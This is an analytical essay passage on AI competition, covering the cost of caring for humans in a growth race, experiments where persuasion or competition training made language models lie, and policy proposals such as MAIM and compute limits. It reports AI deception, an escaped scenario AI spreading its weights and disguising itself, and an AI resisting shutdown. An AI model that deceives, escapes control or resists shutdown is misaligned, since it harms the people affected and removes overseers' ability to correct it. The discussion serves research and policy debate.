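Besides the industrial race between rivals that can't coordinate, the notes list impatient AIs as a case where caring slightly about humans may not be enough. Such AIs would lose much more from a month's delay, by their own standards, than patient ones would. Rivalry could make a patient AI act as if it were impatient.

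### What Christiano and Critch disagree about

Paul Christiano used Shulman's argument against Critch in their debate over the Production Web. He argued that competition doesn't force everyone to reinvest everything, because anyone who spends a little on other things loses very little by it. He estimated that if most people reinvest 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point. He thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would take a fairly small share of output, and that taxes already move more than this from those who save a lot to those who save little.

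Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he expected shortsighted organizations that only want power to overtake the others quickly in the early part of a race between several powers. Christiano asked where their advantage would come from, since someone who cares about human flourishing can also invest nearly all their resources now and use them later.

Critch answered with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficiency first grows up within one of them. It makes its host more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Each change is too small to alarm the leaders, who might otherwise have met and agreed to stop it. Christiano still wanted to know why the efficient subculture got ahead. Critch accepted that he might be thinking of something like Dai's idea that groups with uniform values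 coordinate better.

AIs that look after humans might fall behind if keeping the environment livable became very expensive compared with the size of the economy. Christiano didn't find such a high cost plausible. It seems more plausible for rival AIs whose industry is heating the planet, because they can't keep the planet livable just by setting aside a small part of their income.

### What care costs in a growth race

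Critch and Christiano can both be right, because an AI can lose a negligible part of the universe's resources and still fall far behind its nearest rival.

If industry doubles every *T* months, an AI that waits *D* months will be 2^(−*D*/*T*) times the size of a rival that doesn't wait. A one-month delay leaves it about 6% smaller than its rival if industry doubles yearly, but only half its rival's size if industry doubles monthly. This ratio stays the same afterward if both grow at the same rate. In both cases, the delay itself reduces what the two could eventually reach by less than a billionth.

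An AI that keeps spending a fraction *s* of its investment on people grows more slowly than a rival that spends nothing on them. If the two start at the same size, the AI is 2^(−*sn*) times the rival's size after the rival has doubled *n* times. An AI that spends 1% is 93% of its rival's size after ten years of yearly doubling, and 78% after three years of monthly doubling.

How far such an AI falls behind depends on the number of doublings, however long each one takes. Energy use can double only about 44 times before it matches the sun's total output. An AI that spent 1% of its resources on people throughout would end up 74% as large as a rival that spent nothing on them, which is roughly what Christiano's side would expect. One that spent 10% would be only 5% as large.

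In practice, the share would shrink, since people don't need twice as much food each time industry doubles. If their upkeep takes 10% of an AI's output at first and never grows, the AI ends up about 90% as large as its rival, no matter how long the race lasts.

How far an AI falls behind by supporting humans therefore depends on how large its industry is when it starts. People now consume about three-quarters of what the world produces. Suppose an AI with an industry as large as today's world economy supported everyone at that level, while an equally large rival supported no one. The AI would have only a quarter of its output left to invest, and its industry would end up about a quarter as large as the rival's. If both industries had doubled ten times before the AI began supporting people, its industry would end up less than 0.1% smaller than the rival's.

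Before machines can replace human workers, people produce much of what they consume, so supporting them also helps the AI. Looking after people is probably the greatest burden just after machines have replaced them, before industry has far outgrown their needs. That period comes early in the race, as Critch feared. An AI could reduce the burden by providing only food and basic shelter.

Protecting the Earth itself would be harder, because an AI would have to stop expanding there. Industry on Earth could double only about nine times before its heat warmed the planet by 6°C. An AI that stopped after eight doublings would be half its rival's size after the rival's next doubling, and an eighth of its size after two more. The rival's factories would heat the planet anyway. The AI might do more for people by continuing to grow and building cooled shelters for them, or by moving its industry into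 space.

### When a small gap decides the contest

Whether a 6% gap matters depends on how much the larger AI gains from its size. Economists who study conflict often assume that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths raised to some power *k*. An AI half as strong as its rival then has odds of 1 to 2 if *k* = 1, and 1 to 8 if *k* = 3. The table applies this formula to an AI that would have had an even chance of winning if it had ignored people.

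| What the AI does for people | Size compared with rival | Chance of winning, *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits a month, yearly doubling | 94% | 49% | 46% | 36% |
| Spends 1% for ten years, yearly doubling | 93% | 48% | 45% | 33% |
| Spends 1% for three years, monthly doubling | 78% | 44% | 32% | 8% |
| Waits a month, monthly doubling | 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

The value of *k* is high when the stronger side can destroy the weaker one while losing little itself, and low when defense is easy or luck matters a lot. Nobody knows whether it would be high or low in a war between AIs.

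Even the smallest loss in the table is far larger than a billionth. Suppose people survive only if the AI that spares them also wins. With *k* = 1 and yearly doubling, that AI should wait a month for them only if it values their survival at more than about 3% of everything else it could win. With monthly doubling, the threshold is 50%. Redwood Research gives only a 30% chance that AIs would be motivated to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to people. An AI that valued people's survival at just a thousandth of everything else it could win would let them die in both cases.

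The disadvantage would remain even if the AIs expected to reach a peaceful deal. If they eventually divide the universe according to each one's chance of winning a fight, as in Alexander's values handshake, an AI that is 6% smaller gets about 48.6% of it instead of half.

If both AIs wait, neither falls behind, and each loses less than a billionth. So rivals that care slightly about people have good reason to agree at least to wait, if each can check that the other is doing so.

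Small gaps between AIs also matter less when accidents cause larger ones. An AI whose industry doubles yearly loses as much from a two-week shutdown as from using 1% of its resources to look after people for almost four years. If weaker AIs join forces against whichever is strongest, being slightly smaller may not hurt an AI at all. Looking after people is therefore least risky for an AI in a slow contest with several cautious rivals, and most risky in a fast contest between two AIs that each expect the winner to take everything.

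### Natural selection among AIs

AIs that ignore people might also gradually replace those that care about them, even if no individual AI changes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will probably favor selfish AIs. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which operates when individuals differ (*variation*), later versions resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some kinds spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). Selection doesn't require genes or even reproduction. Developers already build many different AIs, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds.

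Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads at others' expense, whatever it intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Similarly, an AI ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The two may usually behave the same way, but the less scrupulous AI does better whenever it can profit from a crime. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this.

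Much of his argument concerns AIs that companies and armies choose to deploy. Advanced AIs competing on their own behalf would have more control over what they become.

Computers can compare duplicate records and correct errors, so an AI could spread to millions of machines without its aims changing. This would remove variation among its copies but not between it and its rivals. Suppose five AIs start out equal, four divert 1% of their investment to people, and one diverts nothing. After 44 doublings, when energy use would match the sun's output, the one that diverts nothing would have increased its share of industry from 20% to only about 25%. It would need more than 500 doublings to reach 90%. If the other four diverted 10%, however, its share would reach 84% after 44 doublings.

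Hendrycks expects selection to work quickly because AIs could pass through a huge number of generations in a human lifetime. But generations of copying lead to selection only if some kinds of AI gain at the expense of others. If they can gain only by building more factories, the speed of construction limits how fast selection can work. Selection could be much faster if AIs took over one another's computers.

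An AI that guards its aims will pass them on to its copies, but to keep up with its rivals it must also build more capable successors and make sure they share its aims, which people failed to do with AI. If checking each successor adds a week to a 13-week training run, a careful AI will finish 13 generations in the time a careless one finishes 14. If each generation doubles capability, the careful AI will then be half as capable as its rival.

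Hendrycks's argument is probably strongest here, because the aims of an AI that skips this checking could drift toward whatever helps it compete. But an AI that wants only paperclips would have to do the same checking to keep its aims, so this kind of selection works against every AI that takes care to preserve them, including AIs that don't care about people.

AIs that care about people could refuse to trade with an AI that let people die. If the lost trade slowed that AI's growth by more than looking after people would, the AIs that cared would grow faster. A handful of AIs could probably tell whether one of them had abandoned people altogether, but smaller cuts to people's care would be harder to notice, as plex argued about the Minds and their passengers. The AIs that refused would also lose trade, so those that care only slightly about people might leave enforcement to others.

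### Models that training rewards for winning

Experiments with today's models can test a narrower claim, that rewarding an AI only for success weakens its other standards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. Each model, instructed to stay truthful, wrote two competing messages about a real product, candidate or news story. Another model, playing 20 different people, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the more popular message, and in one version of the method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

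With that version of the method, the models changed as follows:

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

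El and Zou count increases in harmful content in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even as the model became more popular. Some of the increases were small. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and the 6.3% gain in sales that they report alongside it came from the other version of the training. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56% of the time, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers.

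A later experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it shifted the juror's opinion.

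When the juror was hard to persuade, the prosecutor made up about one claim per game before training and more than six afterward. But the reward didn't specifically favor lying, since some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's opinion. Some of the made-up claims may not have been deliberate, because training made the models worse at recognizing their own false claims.

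Wei and colleagues also tested how restraint affects persuasion by subtracting points whenever the prosecutor lied, coerced or used other forbidden methods. Use of these methods fell by more than half, but the models' power to shift opinion improved by only about 27%. Without the penalty, it had improved by about 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger.

The restrained models did better when they were first trained on arguments that used no forbidden methods, written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. After this training, the larger model improved by 48.5% with the penalty, while its use of forbidden methods still fell by about 60%. The restrained models had therefore fallen behind partly because they had not found effective honest arguments. More capable AIs might find such arguments more easily, although their rivals would be more capable too.

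AIs that rewrite their own strategies could drift without any new training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, and the client saw only what the bidders said. In single-round bidding, the models lied in at least 84% of sessions even when nobody had told them they could. Explicit permission made them lie more, but none won more than 12% of the time.

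The researchers then let each model study a session and revise its written strategy. When deception was allowed, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more frequently. Deceptive strategies also carried over to new tasks better than honest ones. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that honest agents could not displace it. This conclusion is too strong because each agent revised its strategy only once.

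In all three experiments, an AI won by persuading someone. This matters while people still choose which AIs to use, because companies that compete for customers may train dishonesty into the systems that later become rivals. Once people can't overrule the AIs, the contest will depend more on factories, chips and weapons. An AI would then gain little by lying to customers, although it might still gain by lying to rivals. The experiments didn't give the AIs anyone to look after, so the results don't show how much an AI would lose by keeping people alive.

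*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI models compete without any training to win. Thirteen leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses, usually four at a time, for a simulated year. Their instructions were to make a profit and did not mention honesty. The researchers classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive.

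Most of these emails contained false statements of fact, many of which may have been mistakes. For example, the models made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in their bank records. Among the misaligned emails with summaries of the model's reasoning, only 15% had a summary that confirmed bad intent.

Li and colleagues' results give no sign that the best competitors are the least scrupulous. Among the 12 models that had also run a business alone, profit in that setting had almost no correlation with the rate of misaligned emails, though 12 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

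A rival's behavior mattered more. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from another agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This was partly because some agents misbehaved more than others, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behavior. The odds fell by about 10% with each simulated month, so competition did not make the agents steadily worse.

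## What could give humans a place in the settlement

In a slow contest, an AI could look after people without falling far behind its rivals, but some AI would have to have a reason to do so. People could try to arrange this by building an AI that bargains for them, or by offering misaligned AIs something in exchange for restraint. They could also try to stop the race before it produces several AIs that nobody can overrule.

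### An aligned AI that bargains for people

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people keep the Earth and a quarter of space because the aligned AI, Elara-3, is strong enough that its rivals want a deal with it. Whether people could get a similar deal in reality depends on whether an aligned AI can keep up with rivals that have fewer scruples.

Paul Christiano argues that people with AIs working for them could keep their share of the world's resources. Money, chips and factories are useful for almost any goal. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips finds a good way to acquire such resources, an AI that works for people can do the same and let people decide later how to use them. Suppose people and their AIs control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part the way the misaligned AI uses its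 1%. On average, they should end up with 99% of the total. They might do even better by combining their resources to shut the misaligned AI down.

Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is the premise that people can copy their rivals in this way. The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could use it instead, so the second player can't have one.

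The argument works best when people start with most of the resources. If they start with 30%, they can still copy their rivals, but size may be an advantage that they can't copy. Under the conflict formula used earlier, a side with 30% of the total strength has a 30% chance of winning if *k* = 1, but only about 7% if *k* = 3.

The argument also assumes that people's AIs think as well on people's behalf as misaligned AIs do on their own behalf. Wei Dai doubted this, because people misjudge what will serve them, and an AI that defers to its users will go along with those mistakes. A misaligned rival has no users to defer to and can exploit the errors of AIs that do. People might also reject a winning strategy because they don't understand it.

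Christiano replied that people wouldn't have to choose the strategy. They could tell an AI to make money and keep them in control of it, instead of telling it to start a car company. The AI would have to work out what they would want if they understood the situation. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being switched off if it believed its users really wanted it to keep running. Christiano thought a well-calibrated AI would usually be right about this. Even if he is right, people would have no independent way to tell when the AI was wrong.

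Christiano accepts that strategy-stealing can fail in other ways. People who care less about the distant future than misaligned AIs do will save less, which gives the AIs a one-time advantage. People might also give resources to a misaligned AI because they think at the time that it is a good idea.

### What each kind of AI is better at

Some strategies are open only to an AI that doesn't care what happens to people. The AI Futures Project points out that misaligned AIs are free to cause harm and act without permission, and are also better at propaganda. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 use tens of thousands of disguised bots to spread stories against the United States, while Elara-3 has to obey the law and tell the truth.

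Honesty has advantages too. An honest AI doesn't have to keep a false story consistent, and its honesty makes the next AI easier to align. Elara-2 is truthful about its own behavior, so its developers notice when its aims begin to drift and correct them before they build Elara-3.

An aligned AI's other advantage is human support, which in the scenario gets Elara-3 the computing power to overtake its rivals. But that support depends on people being able to tell which AI is on their side, and many governments in the scenario can't. One reader thought even this scenario was too optimistic, and expected the public to lose interest in the evidence against Agent-4 after a day of news coverage.

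The scenario includes an aligned AI partly because its main author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Even if someone builds one, it may bargain for only some people, as Elara-3 does for the United States and its allies. Before the deal, the United States gives its closest allies votes on a few of the most important AI decisions and makes the rest alone. Other countries would depend on the winners to treat them well.

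### How long a head start lasts

Vanessa Kosoy doubts that aligned AIs can compete on equal terms with misaligned AIs that are already running. To do so, an aligned AI would need safety measures that don't make it any less capable, and Kosoy suspects that this requirement, in its strictest form, is impossible to meet. If so, people would have to give aligned AIs a significant head start.

How long such a head start would last depends on how much safety measures slow the aligned AI. Suppose both AIs improve exponentially, but each doubling takes the aligned AI a fraction *τ* longer than its rival. If the aligned AI starts *H* months earlier, the rival catches up *H*/*τ* months after its own start. A six-month head start therefore lasts five years if safety measures make each doubling take 10% longer, but only one year if they make it take 50% longer.

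The aligned AI would need to secure an enforceable settlement before its lead ran out. Reducing the burden of safety measures can matter as much as starting earlier, because halving *τ* extends the lead as much as doubling *H* does. Theft could end the lead much sooner.

### Deals between people and misaligned AIs

Even a misaligned AI might settle for a share of the resources it wants. In the scenario, Agent-4 thinks it could get resources either by taking over the world or by making a deal with people.

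People would have the most to offer while they can still overrule the AIs. They could promise not to delete an AI, give it computing power for its own projects, grant it legal rights, or reserve part of outer space for it. In return, the AI could admit its real aims, stop trying to escape, or report what other AIs were planning. After that, the AIs could take most of what people own without giving anything in return.

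How much people must offer depends on how far the AI trusts them. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimated for themselves, and cares only about its average share. It should then accept any guaranteed offer above 10% of everything. But if it thinks people have only a 50% chance of keeping their promise, they must offer at least 20%. If it puts that chance at 20%, they must offer at least half.

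People might be willing to give up less than that. If they have a 90% chance of winning and regard the harm from war as equal to 15% of everything at stake, they should give up no more than 25%. A deal is then possible only if the AI sees at least a 40% chance that people will keep their word.

An AI has good reasons to put the chance lower. Developers often test AIs in invented situations, so it might suspect that the offer was another test. Most of the payment would come long after the AI had given up its opportunity to attack, when people would gain by breaking the promise and a different government might be in power. Admitting its aims could also get the AI shut down, because an honest confession would establish that it was misaligned. In the scenario, the White House orders Agent-4's shutdown after concluding that it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

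People have equally good reasons not to trust the AI. Agent-4 tells governments that they will be able to see everything it does and switch it off if it stops serving the national interest. By then its weights have spread across the internet, so each government can switch off only its own copies. The AI Futures Project thinks people couldn't get a credible commitment from AIs so much more capable than they are.

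Some trades require much less trust. An AI could reveal a flaw in a data center's security, or the place where another AI had hidden a copy of itself, and people could check the information before giving anything in return. These trades wouldn't secure anyone a place in the settlement, but they might expose a dangerous AI while people could still stop it.

A deal with one AI or one government does little about the others. A rival AI could also make a better offer, as in Ruthenis's story of the tribe and the two colonizers. People can try to outbid a misaligned AI for other people's support, but this may not work either. In the scenario, the United States sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4, but more than a dozen refuse because they would still depend on the United States.

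### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

People would not need to bargain with misaligned AIs if nobody built AIs that people couldn't overrule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes one way to stop anyone from building them. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state aggressively tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this, so none would try.

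The sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

MAIM's main appeal is that it doesn't require states to trust one another. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence.

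However, a state can respond only to what it can see. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks has suggested that states should act when a rival has thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which he expects to take months to produce a superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that this is about as late as anyone could act, and that the process might be faster. It adds that automation increases gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to attack.

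Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but has to make a believable threat before other states will accept inspections.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. If someone corrupts a model during training, its developers can restore an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. If sabotage slowed each side by a quarter, for example, a race that would have taken 24 months would take 32, and neither side would gain on the other.

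MIRI grants that cautious leaders might still give up a project if they thought it was likely to fail. But if sabotage can only cause delay, a determined state may not be deterred unless its rivals threaten something worse, and such threats could lead to war. If rivals focused their sabotage on the leading project, they would also keep the projects closer together. If deterrence then failed, several powerful AIs would be more likely to arrive at about the same time.

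### Verified limits on computing power

MIRI wants states to act much earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Factories and data centers are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and a state that broke the limits would still be far from superintelligence. But people would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Enforcement would still take a lot of work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the massive infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor and enforce. Large data centers are hard to hide, but inspectors would also have to find out what the chips inside are doing.

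In the AI Futures Project's scenario, inspectors at first rely on methods simple enough to check by eye, such as cutting the high-speed cables between chips in the data centers that stay on. Those chips can still run models that answer users' questions, but they can't train a large model. Later, people install tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm a server isn't training AI, and then they reconnect the cables.

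Such devices have to exist before anyone needs them. In the scenario, the American government begins to consider a joint pause with China only in October 2027, when its verification technology isn't ready and a copy of Agent-4 has already escaped. The scenario's author says the measures taken later in the story work only because people had invested in them beforehand. He is also unsure whether inspectors could reliably recognize a copy of Agent-4, because it would try to disguise itself.

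A fixed limit would also weaken as training methods improved. If someone hid 5% of the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI, and the amount needed halved every year, the hidden chips would be enough after a little more than four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, find the hidden chips, or restrict research into better methods, and research is much harder to monitor than a data center.

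### A speed limit on AI research

Some AI companies now support a more modest policy of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

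*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build future models. Amodei suggested starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency lengthen it.

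Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investor pressure to keep up in the race. The company has also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

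The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic could lose control of its AI after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

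The six waits would gain less than 84 days, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model during each one. If the new model would make research twice as fast, 14 days of work with the old one achieves what the new one would in seven, so the waits gain only 42 days. If no progress happened during the waits, as Häggström assumes, six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for useful work such as developing and installing the verification devices that a stricter agreement would need.

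Anthropic isn't willing to wait that long unless its competitors do too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes even six weeks a substantial delay. A company with a two-month lead could lose it within a generation or two if it waited 60 days each time. Häggström answers that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. In late 2026 this became a public debate about whether a leading company should stop on its own to raise awareness. Scott Alexander argued against stopping, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagreed with him.

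Amodei thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He would rather have Anthropic lead a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice.

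Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race toward superintelligence, and that its safety practices are woefully inadequate. The case for staying in front is also weaker because, as Amodei admits, being ahead speeds up the whole field, and a company in second place can still improve standards, though less effectively.

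In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the first essay by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. The November proposals partly answer this, since they would give an agency the power to lengthen the wait, but they are only an outline and have not become law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry, and the United States has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of these measures prevents a company from using a new model, on the day it finishes training, to build the next one.

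### What would have to be true

The proposals differ in how much time they need. Sabotage, inspections and waiting periods can work only if AI takes months or years to become dangerous. If it takes weeks, people will have only the safeguards they have already installed. A very fast takeoff could still go well if an aligned AI were in the lead, since it could win outright, but nobody could arrange that at the last minute.

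These routes also depend on different kinds of promises. An aligned AI can secure a share for people only if the AIs can bind one another, perhaps by building an enforcer. A direct deal requires more, because it has to bind a strong party to a much weaker one. An agreement to stop the race has to bind only states, which have accepted inspections of their nuclear weapons. States have broken such agreements, but people can usually detect a violation without understanding the mind of a superintelligence.

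If looking after people would put an AI far behind its rivals, an aligned AI would need a long head start, and a misaligned one would have good reason to break any promise to protect people. People would then have to rely on stopping the race. If looking after people would put an AI only slightly behind, they would have a reasonable chance even after several powerful AIs existed, as long as at least one of them was on their side.

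Slowing AI development could improve humans' chances of a place in the settlement by giving developers time to align their AIs. But if only the most careful company slows down, it gives up the head start that an aligned AI might need. A less careful competitor could then be the first to build an AI that nobody can overrule.
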